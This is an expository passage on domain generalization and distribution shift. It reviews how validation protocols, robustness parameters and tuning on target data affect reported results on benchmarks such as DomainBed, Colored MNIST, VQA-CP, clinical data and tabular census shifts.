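By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for training on several environments and predicting in a new one, but they had used different networks and chosen the settings in different ways, so the results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms, including ERM, under the same conditions in DomainBed. They used seven image datasets, each with three to six environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each environment served once as the target.

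For each algorithm and target, they drew 20 random combinations of settings. They then chose among the same 20 combinations in three ways: by training-environment validation, by leave-one-environment-out validation and by oracle validation. Apart from chance, any difference between the three results therefore comes from the choice of settings. With three repetitions of the whole study, this took 45,900 networks. (The figures here are from the first version of the study, released in July 2020. A later version covers more algorithms.)

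No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the protocols. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO, with each environment treated as a group, did slightly worse than ERM, averaging 65.5% against 67.0% under training-environment validation and 68.4% against 68.9% under oracle validation. The protocol made a larger difference than the algorithm, with ERM averaging only 63.8% under leave-one-environment-out validation.

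### How a held-out environment selected a bad setting

Most of that drop comes from one dataset of colored digits, Colored MNIST, which Eastwood and colleagues also used. A digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment, because the designers corrupted a quarter of the labels. Color matches the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

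The table gives the accuracy for each target, in percent. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty when the best final layer of the network differs between training environments. The weight of that penalty is IRM's robustness parameter, and the search covered weights from 0.1 to 100,000.

| Algorithm | Color matches label in target | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle |
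|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90% | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 |
| ERM | 80% | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 |
| ERM | 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| ERM | Average | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 90% | 72.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| IRM | 80% | 73.2 | 49.5 | 72.8 |
| IRM | 10% | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| IRM | Average | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Leave-one-environment-out validation did badly even on the two easier targets, and the way the data was built suggests why. When the target is the environment where color matches 90% of the time, color matches 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. A network trained on both learns to use shape, because color is right only about 45% of the time across the two. Training-environment validation scores networks trained on both, and the chosen ones reached 72.7% on the target.

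Leave-one-environment-out validation never scores such a network. With two training environments, each candidate trains on only one, so it cannot learn that color is unreliable. A network trained where color matches the label 80% of the time predicts from color and gets 10% in the other environment. A network trained where color matches 10% of the time learns the reverse rule and gets 20%. A well-trained candidate therefore averages about 15%, while one that has learned nothing gets 50% by guessing, so the protocol favors settings under which the network barely learns. After retraining on both environments, the chosen settings gave accuracies of 46% to 50%.

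The held-out environment here was a real and very large shift, and validating on it worked worse than using no shift at all. This is partly because holding out one of two environments leaves only one for training, which gives no information about how environments differ. With ten training environments, nine would remain to compare.

The failure is simpler when color matches the label only 10% of the time in the target. Color matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments, so both practical protocols select networks that rely on it. Group DRO doesn't solve this either, because its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training environments. In any such mixture, color matches the label at least 80% of the time, so the target lies outside the set whatever the settings.

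The search did include much better settings for IRM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used oracle validation, choosing the settings on target data, IRM's accuracy on this target rose from 10% to 65.2%. A researcher who reported only the 65.2% would credit IRM with an improvement that depends entirely on having target labels.

### How much the choice of protocol matters elsewhere

Oracle validation gave ERM about two points more accuracy than training-environment validation, averaged over the seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took this as a sign that selection methods may have room to improve. But nearly all of the gain came from two datasets, Colored MNIST and a set of wild-animal photographs from cameras at four locations. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. On the other five datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

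The poor average of leave-one-environment-out validation depends even more on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 68.7% with this protocol and 69.5% with training-environment validation. So the two protocols give similar results on most of these image datasets, which fits Zaveri's later finding of no reliable difference between them.

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) built variants of Colored MNIST to see whether the result depended on the dataset's exact numbers. They varied the share of corrupted labels, the average reliability of color and the difference between the two training environments, and tried 20 random settings for each method. When they chose settings by validating on the training environments, no method did significantly better than ERM. The gains appeared only when they chose settings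 on the target, as most papers proposing such methods had done. They suggest this is one reason why methods that work on colored digits do not work on medical data.

### A test set with the usual answers reversed

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. People who write questions for such datasets tend to ask about things in the photograph, so the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". A model can score well on these questions without using the photograph.

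In 2018, researchers built a test for this weakness, VQA-CP, by re-dividing an existing dataset. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped each type by answer, and randomly assigned each group to the training set or the test set. If most questions of one type with the answer "yes" go into the training set, most test questions of that type have the answer "no". The answer frequencies in the test set are therefore roughly the inverse of those in the training set.

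Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined how other researchers had used this test. The dataset has no official validation set, so most papers had chosen their settings on the test set, usually without the kind of limit that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put on oracle validation. Many of the methods also relied, openly or indirectly, on knowing that the answer frequencies reverse.

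To show how well a program could score using that knowledge alone, Teney and colleagues wrote one that ignores the photograph and most of the question. It identifies the question's type and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rare for that type in training. On the test set's yes/no questions, it scored 83%, compared with 73% for the best published method at the time and 43% for an ordinary trained model, which did worse than the 50% expected from chance. On the yes/no questions among 8,000 that Teney and colleagues had held out from the training set, the program scored 55%.

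### Tuning a penalty on the reversed answers

Teney and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty similar to those in published methods. They paired each training question $q_i$ with its own photograph $v_i$ and also with a randomly chosen photograph $\tilde v_i$, and minimized

$$\sum_i \ell(q_i,v_i,a_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i s(q_i,\tilde v_i,a_i).$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss for the correct answer $a_i$. In the second, *s* is the probability that the model assigns to $a_i$ when it is given the wrong photograph. A model that answers from the question alone assigns $a_i$ a high probability with either photograph, so the penalty should push it to use the photograph. The weight λ is the robustness parameter, and λ = 0 is ordinary training.

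A model can also reduce the penalty in an easier way, by learning to avoid answers that were common in training. Because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering the probability of the usual answer raises that of the others, which improves the model's score on the test set.

| λ | Held-out questions from the training set | Test set | After retraining on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
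| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 59.2% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |

A weight of 12 gave the best overall accuracy on the test set, raising it by 16.6 points, but it lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on questions like those in training. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what share of future questions follow the reversed pattern. If the rest resemble the training questions, ordinary training is the best of the three choices when that share is below about 31%, and a weight of 12 is best only when it is above about 54%. Anyone who tunes on the test set alone is in effect assuming that every future question will follow the reversed pattern.

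A model that has learned to avoid the usual answers is protected against one particular shift, in which those answers become rare. It gains little protection if the photographs come from a different kind of camera or if people phrase their questions differently. Teney and colleagues point out that many of the published methods would fail or need considerable rework if the bias came from somewhere other than the first words of the question.

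### Why the usual check missed the loss

Other researchers usually checked performance on ordinary questions by retraining the method on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP came, and testing it on questions from that dataset. The right-hand column of the table shows the result. At λ = 12, performance drops by only 2.7 points, so the method appears to do little harm on ordinary questions.

However, the check measures a retrained model rather than the one that scored 55.4% on the test set. VQA v2 pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally common. A method that works by avoiding the usual answer has little to avoid in such data, so the retrained model behaves almost normally. Testing the original model on held-out training questions reveals its loss of 10.5 points.

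This mistake is easy to make with any robustness parameter, because the same value of λ can have a strong effect on one training set and a weak one on another. Teney and colleagues recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of question, with the same settings.

### A smaller gain on harder questions

Teney and colleagues separately analyzed questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number, such as "What is the person doing?". These questions have more than a thousand possible answers, so guessing hardly ever works. The program that preferred rare answers got 0.02% of these questions right in the test set. A gain on them is therefore much more likely to come from using the photograph.

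The best weight for these questions was 5 instead of 12. It raised their test accuracy from 44.0% to 46.0%, while their accuracy on the held-out training questions fell from 55.7% to 53.4%. Teney and colleagues took the small drop as a sign that generalization had really improved. That is plausible, since the gain can't come from lucky guessing, but the drop is slightly larger than the gain. They had also chosen the weight by its test results.

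They then trained models on these harder questions alone, which gives a more complete curve:

| λ | Held-out questions from the training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 58.2% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 54.9% | 47.0% |
| 12 | 53.3% | 46.2% |

A modeler who looks only at the test column would choose a weight of 4. A weight of 2 seems better, because it has almost the same test accuracy and loses less accuracy on ordinary questions. A weight of 12 scored best on all questions together, but nearly all the gain on the harder questions is gone, and accuracy on ordinary questions falls by almost six points. The overall score was misleading because yes/no and number questions dominated it, and a model could get those right by avoiding common answers.

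### Validation environments between training and target

Researchers working on VQA-CP tuned on the target's own shift, while the usual protocols on Colored MNIST provided no information about the target's shift. Some researchers have built a validation environment that lies between the training environments and the target.

Zhang and colleagues built a shift using records of 30,680 patients in American intensive care units. The model predicted from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in the hospital. They trained on patients from three regions, validated on hospitals with no recorded region, and tested on hospitals in the South. They measured performance by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

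They then added a false clue, a column containing the true outcome with some entries flipped. In the strongest version, the column was correct for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation hospitals, and 10% in the South. In weaker versions, it was less reliable in the training regions. The table shows the AUROC in the South for ERM and Group DRO, with settings chosen either on held-out patients from the training regions or on the validation hospitals.

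| How often the added column is correct in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation hospitals | Group DRO, chosen on training regions | Group DRO, chosen on validation hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.317 | 0.677 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.724 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| No column added | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.856 | 0.860 |

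In the strongest version, validating on the intermediate environment made a large difference. Models chosen on the training regions ranked patients worse than chance because they relied on a column that was now usually wrong. In the validation hospitals, the column carried no information, so models that relied heavily on it scored poorly.

ERM improved as much as Group DRO, although it has no robustness parameter and its search covered only ordinary settings such as the learning rate. IRM did best in this version, with 0.733, but its lead over ERM was smaller than the spread of ERM's own results across repetitions. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of validation data rather than robust training. Every method still stayed well below the 0.87 that ERM reached without the extra column, so a modeler who had known to distrust the column would have done better to delete it.

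Zhang and colleagues also removed patients selectively, so that in the training regions 60% to 80% of the remaining men died but 5% to 15% of the women. The death rate was 30% for both sexes in the validation hospitals, and 10% for men and 50% for women in the South. Choosing settings on the validation hospitals raised ERM's AUROC from 0.652 to 0.689. Hiding the patient's sex from the model, with settings chosen on the training regions, raised it to 0.766. As with the false column, knowing which input was unreliable helped more than having a good validation set.

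In the unmodified data, the intermediate environment gave ERM no advantage. The hospitals in the South were not very different from the others, since a model trained on the other regions did about as well in the South as one trained there. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of several robustness penalties on these data, performance in the South sometimes fell significantly, and the best results came from weights so small that training was effectively ERM.

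Results on chest X-rays were similar despite a clear shift. Zhang and colleagues trained on images from Boston and Stanford, validated on images from Bethesda and tested on images from a hospital in Spain. For detecting pneumonia, ERM's AUROC was 0.718 with settings chosen on the training hospitals and 0.697 with settings chosen on Bethesda, a difference well within the variation between runs. Bethesda was not one of the training hospitals, but the researchers had not arranged for its data to fall between the American training data and the Spanish test data.

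### A balanced validation environment

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, used a similar design with photographs of animals and vehicles. In training, about 96% of the animals were in a forest or on grass, and about 96% of the vehicles were on snow or on a beach. In the test set, 90% of each had the opposite kind of background. The validation environment had 50 animals and 50 vehicles on each of the four backgrounds, so the background did not predict the class.

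Such an environment can reveal a model that uses only the background, since that model would score about 50%. It is less reliable for choosing between models that use both the background and the object. Suppose model A correctly classifies 98% of photographs with the usual background and 60% of those with the opposite background, while model B correctly classifies 82% and 72%.

| Environment | Share with the usual background | Model A | Model B |
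|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 96% | 96.5% | 81.6% |
| Validation | 50% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Test | 10% | 63.8% | 73.0% |

The balanced environment narrows A's lead from 15 points to two, but A still scores higher there, even though B is much better on the target. The validation shift is in the right direction but only about half as large as the target shift. A modeler who knew this could put more weight on the photographs with an unusual background. In the actual experiment, sixteen algorithms tuned on the balanced environment had test accuracies between 66.6% and 74.3%, and ERM's was 72.1%. Only one beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error. With 400 validation photographs, a score near 72% has a standard error of about two points, so the choice among close candidates was also partly luck.

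### Using pairs to find the direction of the shift

A validation environment gives the modeler one score for each candidate and no explanation for it. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, get the direction of the shift from a different source. They use pairs of examples that ought to receive the same prediction, such as the same bird against two backgrounds:

1. Convert both members of each pair into numerical features with a fixed, pretrained network, and subtract one from the other.
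2. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
3. Remove the top *r* directions from the features of every example.
4. Train the predictor on what remains.

The modeler chooses the robustness parameter *r* on validation data. If *r* is too small, the predictor can still use some of the background, and if it is too large, the predictor loses information about the bird. In the linear models of Kostin and colleagues, the modeler had to assume the directions of possible shifts. The pairs replace some of those assumptions with data.

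Researchers more often use such pairs in a penalty equal to λ times the average squared difference between the two predictions in a pair. The effect of a given λ then depends on the collection of pairs. If the differences along the background direction have a variance of 4 in one collection and 9 in another, the same λ penalizes reliance on the background more than twice as much in the second. Removing that direction has the same effect in both cases, so a tuned *r* can still work after a change of pairs that would make a tuned λ wrong. On colored digits and bird photographs, Bai and colleagues found that removing directions improved mean accuracy on the shifted data for each of eight training objectives, and gave a higher mean than the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons.

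Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the target loss in which the error from noisy pairs falls with the square root of the number of pairs. But even a thousand pairs that vary only the background give no information about any other change. In a dataset of car photographs, both the background and a nearby object were misleading clues. Combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied the object gave higher accuracy on the worst group than either kind alone.

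The chosen *r* can still be too small when the pairs are good. Suppose the pairs reveal both directions, with the background's first, but only the background changes in the validation environment. Removing the object's direction then lowers the validation score, because the object is still a useful clue there. The modeler therefore stops at *r* = 1, and the model fails when the object changes.

### What a built shift can prove

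A single constructed example can refute a general claim. Colored MNIST shows that validating on a shifted environment can be worse than validating on unshifted data, and VQA-CP shows that a large gain on a shifted test set can come with almost no gain in the ability the test was meant to measure. Because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest fixed, there is little doubt about the cause. They can also vary the strength of the shift, as Zhang and colleagues did with their false column, to find how strong it must be before a protocol begins to matter.

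A built shift can't show how often such cases occur. Zhang and colleagues offer several reasons why methods that help on altered data fail to help on real medical images. The correlations they built were extreme and often involved a single variable, whereas real ones are subtler and harder to isolate. They could also make the training environments as diverse as they liked. With real data, nobody knows how many misleading features exist or how many environments it would take to reveal them. The intermediate validation environments are also limited because their designers already knew the target. A modeler who doesn't know in which direction the target will differ can't tell whether an available environment lies between the training data and the target.

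Success on one built shift is also weak evidence about a shift of another kind. Ye and colleagues separate two kinds. Diversity shift comes from features that appear in only one of the environments, such as the outlines of a cartoon when all the training images are photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that appear in both but go with different labels. They measure it as

$$\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\bigl|\,p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\,\bigr|\,dz,$$

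where *p* describes the training environment, *q* the target, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of features *z* found in both that don't determine the label. Suppose color matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the target, and both colors are equally common. For each color the sum is 0.8 + 0.8, so the correlation shift is 0.8. Their estimate from images, which uses a neural network to find the relevant features, was 0.67.

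None of the sixteen algorithms that Ye and colleagues tested did better than ERM on both kinds of shift. Group DRO beat ERM by 2.6 percentage points on Colored MNIST, with settings chosen on the target data, but trailed it by 5.8 points on wildlife photographs from new locations. IRM had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, 60.2% compared with 29.9% for ERM. With settings again chosen on the target data, it was 1.8 points behind ERM on celebrity photographs in which the researchers had built a correlation between sex and hair color.

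Ye and colleagues also tried three of the algorithms on ImageNet-V2, one of the recreated image collections that Cauchois and colleagues used to test their prediction sets. Nobody designed a shift into it, and people can hardly tell it from the original, but Ye and colleagues estimate a correlation shift of 0.49 and almost no diversity shift. The three algorithms had matched or beaten ERM in the study's overall ranking on datasets dominated by diversity shift, but on ImageNet-V2 ERM had the highest accuracy, at 32.4%, compared with 31.9%, 31.0% and 28.3% for the other three.

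## Benchmark evidence from tabular data

Tabular data is a good source of natural shifts because governments and companies collect the same columns in many places and years. For example, a researcher can train a model on California's census records and test it on those of every other state. Large benchmarks of this kind help researchers test whether the radius matters as much as the theory suggests and whether settings tuned on one population work on another.

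### What shifts in real tables look like

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift. Across 19 kinds of model, source accuracy and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy.

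A high correlation between source and target performance across tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the best candidate on the source will also be one of the best on the target. The correlation can be high partly because some tasks are easier than others on both source and target data, which doesn't help a modeler who tunes on source data choose between candidates for one task.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), compares candidates within one source-target pair at a time. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets. Three come from the US census and are used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has moved in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. The study tested 22 methods with 200 configurations each for every source-target pair, more than 86,000 in total.

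To find out what kind of shift caused each loss of accuracy, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method moves from source to target in three steps, using a "shared" distribution of inputs that are reasonably common in both. Suppose age group is the only input, and 80% of people in the source are under 40, compared with 20% in the target. The shared distribution is then half under 40 and half older. In the source, the model's error rate is 10% for younger people and 20% for older people. In the target, it is 15% for younger people and 35% for older people.

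1. Start with the source, where the error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.
2. Change the mix of people to the shared one and keep the source's error rates. The error rises to 15%.
3. Keep that mix and switch to the target's error rates. The error rises to 25%.
4. Change the mix to the target's. The error rises to 31%.

Steps 2 and 4 change only who is in the data, so their 9 of the 19 points come from the X-shift. Step 3 compares the same mix of people in both places, so its 10 points come from the Y|X-shift.

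The table shows results for seven selected cases. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a straight-line fit on source accuracy, across all methods and configurations.

| Task, source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
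| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Source accuracy predicts target accuracy fairly well in the last two rows, where X-shifts dominate, and much less well in the others. For traffic accidents, it explains less than 4% of the variation in target accuracy. Since very poor configurations usually do badly everywhere, source accuracy may be even worse at ranking the good ones.

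The shift in the last row is the only one that Liu and colleagues built themselves. They changed the mix of ages among Californians because they found so few natural cases in which X-shifts dominated. Y|X-shifts accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. (The paper's introduction gives a rounder figure of 80%.) Liu and colleagues suspect that Y|X-shifts arise from missing columns, such as the state of the local economy.

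Older tests of robustness on tables often compared demographic groups in the same data, such as white men and non-white women. To check how demanding these tests are, Liu and colleagues calculated the relative regret,

$$\frac{\text{target error of the model trained on the source}}{\text{lowest target error of any available model}}-1.$$

An error of 30% where 20% was achievable gives a relative regret of 50%. The regret was small for the demographic comparisons, so a model trained on the largest group was already close to the best possible for the smallest one, and robust training had little room to improve it. This may help explain an earlier result in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022). Across more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets, ordinary tree-based models performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness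 or fairness, whichever score was used to select models.

### How much the radius matters

The same four researchers have since expanded their study as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. A November 2024 version covers 60,000 configurations on five datasets and concentrates on DRO and methods for unbalanced data. The August 2025 version covers 90,000 configurations of 45 methods on eight datasets, with 172 source-target pairs. Y|X-shifts are again the most common kind. Wang and colleagues found that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and that their results varied greatly with the type of shift. They also found that model class and hyperparameters mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

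A model class is the general form of a model, such as a linear model, a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees. Researchers usually present DRO without specifying a model class, but they have to pick one to run it. In the 2023 version, every DRO method used a neural network, while the methods for unbalanced data and for fairness used XGBoost, a tree ensemble that tends to do better on tabular data. A direct comparison between DRO and XGBoost therefore mixes the effect of robust training with that of the network. The budget of 200 configurations also covers a smaller share of DRO's grid, which contains every combination of network and robustness settings.

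Namkoong's talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (about 2024) describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that separates these effects. It relates accuracy to the model class, the distance that defines the uncertainty set, the radius, the type of shift and the validation score, adjusting for the task and the state. Model class mattered most. The effect of the uncertainty set varied with the outcome being predicted. DRO was also unreliable when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what it is designed to improve.

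Tree ensembles aren't necessarily more robust, however. In the 2023 version, they were competitive on the target in six of the seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other models did. Their advantage may come from fitting the source better. That advantage is still useful, and it suggests that the grid in step 3 of the recipe should include different model classes as well as different radii, since the choice of radius may matter less than the choice of model class.

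The radius has a weak effect partly because the adversary prepares the model for the wrong populations. Namkoong compared the worst-case distribution from a DRO model trained on California data with data from real states, and the two did not match. In another test, on public health insurance, the researchers trained tree ensembles on DRO's worst-case distribution. Accuracy improved in the worst of 50 target states, but overall accuracy on the targets fell a lot. This resembles the two-machine example, where a larger radius adds protection only in the directions that the set already covers.

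The shape of the uncertainty set can matter more when the modeler uses knowledge about the shift. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, the researchers limited the adversary to changing a few columns together with the outcome, because they had found that the relation between income and insurance coverage shifted most. Results varied a lot with the columns they selected. So the finding that uncertainty sets matter less than model class applies to commonly used sets and need not hold for every possible set. But designing a better set this way requires data from the target, or at least from places that differ from the source in a similar way.

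### Four ways to choose settings for Puerto Rico

In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues tested whether a better validation protocol could make up for the lack of knowledge about the target. They trained models on Californians' incomes, tested them in Puerto Rico, and selected configurations in four ways:

- the highest average accuracy on held-out Californians
- the smallest difference in performance between subgroups of Californians
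- the highest accuracy on the worst-off subgroup of Californians
- the highest average accuracy on validation data from Puerto Rico

The first three protocols gave similar results. The fourth, oracle validation, substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles. It improved the methods that adjust for unbalanced data only slightly, although their results also depended heavily on configuration.

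The first three protocols gave similar results, even though the second and third were designed to select for robustness. The 200 configurations of a DRO method evidently included some that suited Puerto Rico better, but no score calculated from Californian data could identify them. Worst-group scoring can help when the shift increases the share of a group on which the model already does badly. In Puerto Rico, however, people had different incomes from Californians with the same recorded characteristics.

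Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by fitting one model to each population and finding the kinds of people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs usually require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers suspected that language was the missing factor. When they added English proficiency from the census records, XGBoost's loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods.

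This is larger than the gain from any choice of radius in the benchmark, but it is narrow. The same column made no significant difference when the researchers tested it on the move from California to South Dakota. A new column can therefore be as specific to one shift as a tuned parameter. But the column comes with an explanation, so a modeler can judge in advance that it is more likely to help in Puerto Rico than in South Dakota.

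### What a small target sample can do

Liu and colleagues conclude that even a small target sample is useful for choosing a configuration. They also tried using target data for training, adding 250 examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian data for five ordinary methods. Accuracy improved more when the examples came from the group where the two populations differed most than when they were drawn at random. But finding that group also required target data, about 4,000 records from Puerto Rico and South Dakota in the case study, so a modeler with only 250 would have to guess which group to sample.

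Validation needs more examples when the candidates' accuracies are closer. If exactly one of two models is right for a tenth of the people, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{0.1/n}$. That is 5.6 percentage points with 32 examples, 2 points with 250 and 1 point with 1,000. With 250 examples, validation can thus detect a five-point difference between two models, but it is of little use for comparing neighboring radii whose accuracies differ by half a point.

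The best of many scores also tends to overestimate the model's true performance, so a small sample is more useful for choosing among a few quite different models than among hundreds of configurations. The modeler can use source data to select those few models.

Many modelers have no such sample when they need it. Duan and colleagues point out that a company may have to wait months to learn which customers have left, and that privacy rules can block access to data from other regions or business units. The most recent source records are then often the closest substitute, but using them for validation leaves fewer recent records for training. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), Cai and Ye identify how modelers split dated records between training and validation as a key issue for neural networks on tabular data.

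### Tuning on source data as the shift grows

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) used seven engineering datasets to measure how far the gains from source validation carry over as the target moves further from the source. The models predict an interval, such as a range for the strength of a piece of concrete, that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The modeler has to choose their settings without data from the target, as with the radius of a DRO model, although these models do not use DRO.

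The researchers tested each model under three conditions. In the first, the test data come from the source. In the second, a mild shift, source and target overlap but have different mixes. On most of the datasets, a record one standard deviation above average on a chosen variable, such as outdoor temperature, has an 18% chance of being in the source, while a record one standard deviation below average has an 82% chance. In the third, a hard shift, the source contains little or nothing like the target. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old predicts the strength of older concrete, or a model trained on a power plant's cooler hours predicts its output in the hottest quarter.

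Eight of the 12 methods were tuned directly, always on held-out source data. Most searches tried eight configurations, always including the default. The score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. For example, an interval from 20 to 30 scores 10 + 40 = 50 if the true value is 31. Tuning eight methods on seven datasets with five repetitions gave 280 comparisons between tuned and default settings for each condition.

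The table shows how well improvement in validation predicted improvement in testing, measured by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the two had the same order, and 0 means that their orders were unrelated.

| Test data | Rank correlation of gains | How often tuning beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Mild shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Tuning on source data was about as useful under a mild shift as under no shift, but it was no better than chance under a hard shift. The comparisons cover only seven datasets, so the exact correlations could easily differ on another collection, but the difference between mild and hard shifts is large.

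The average change under hard shift is nearly zero because large improvements and large losses cancel out. One method builds its intervals from a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. A setting called the kernel controls how quickly the uncertainty grows, so it is similar to a robustness parameter. Source validation usually favored a different kernel from the default. On a dataset of ship engines running at higher speeds than in training, switching kernels reduced the share of true values inside the intervals from 100% to 54% and made the score 419% worse. On a dataset of buildings with more glass than in training, it raised the share from 25% to 72% and improved the score by 60%. The modeler could not have predicted either result from the source data, because the kernels differ most in regions where the source has no data.

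X-shifts can be harder than Y|X-shifts, although the census results might suggest otherwise. Inputs the model has never seen are a much more serious problem than a change in the mix of familiar ones. Five of the seven hard shifts take the model to inputs outside its training range, and there the intervals of the 11 methods that always give an answer contained the true value only 46% of the time on average. In the other two, the inputs overlap with the training inputs but their relation to the outcome changes, and the average was 81%.

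One of those two datasets comes from an air-quality sensor beside an Italian road. The models were trained on data from the months before December 2004 and tested on the following winter. On held-out hours from the earlier period, 93% to 97% of true values fell inside the intervals of the four methods examined month by month. From December to March, only 69% to 74% fell inside the Gaussian process's intervals. Lawal and colleagues note that the shift is seasonal, so validation on the preceding months would not reveal it. The modeler would need data from an earlier winter, which the sensor had not recorded.

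How the modeler splits the source data matters even without a shift. In a jet engine dataset, many rows come from the same engine. When the researchers adjusted the intervals using randomly chosen rows instead of whole engines, one method's intervals contained 90% of the true values on new engines, down from 96%. Rows from an engine in the training data are easier to predict, so the intervals came out too narrow.

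All tuning in this benchmark used unshifted source data, so the correlation of 0.04 is evidence against relying on ordinary validation when the target is very different from the source. It doesn't show whether validating on a shifted environment would have worked better.

### When the validation curve is flat

The validation score sometimes hardly changes with the parameter, as Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*. Their method gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment and penalizes a predictor that doesn't suit every environment. They measure the fit by how much the loss in each environment would change if all predictions were scaled up slightly. The loss barely changes if the predictor already suits that environment.

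On a house-price task, models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 predicted the prices of houses built between 1950 and 2000. The researchers tried values from 1 to 100 for a setting that scales the penalty. The loss in the worst validation environment stayed between 0.3534 and 0.3543, while the loss in the worst test environment ranged from 0.6114 to 0.7515. The highest validation loss was only 0.3% above the lowest, compared with 23% for the test loss.

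With a curve this flat, the choice of penalty depends on tiny differences that could easily reverse with another sample of houses. Any convenient value would do for houses like those in the validation set, but a modeler can't tell from the flat curve alone whether the penalty matters for newer houses. On a synthetic task, the same range of penalties changed the worst test accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, so the penalty can be unimportant on test data too.

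Some of the variation in the house-price test may also be chance. In a separate comparison, the method's worst test loss on this task had a standard deviation of 0.118 across five runs. If the runs behind the range of 0.61 to 0.75 varied as much, an average of five would have a standard error of about 0.05, and several such averages could differ by 0.14 even if the penalty had no effect. The validation score is not a reason to prefer one penalty over another, because either the differences are chance and there is no best value to find, or they are real and validation failed to find it.

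The two-machine example shows that a curve can be nearly flat even when there is a real difference. Suppose the modeler protects only the first machine and validates on a hospital where that machine is off by 1.

| Radius | Validation loss, first machine off by 1 | Target loss, second machine off by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 1.248 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 1.416 |

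The validation losses differ by at most 0.07. With 100 patients, each loss has a standard error of about 0.06, so the modeler might reasonably treat the four values as equivalent. In the target environment, however, the largest radius has nearly twice the loss of the smallest.

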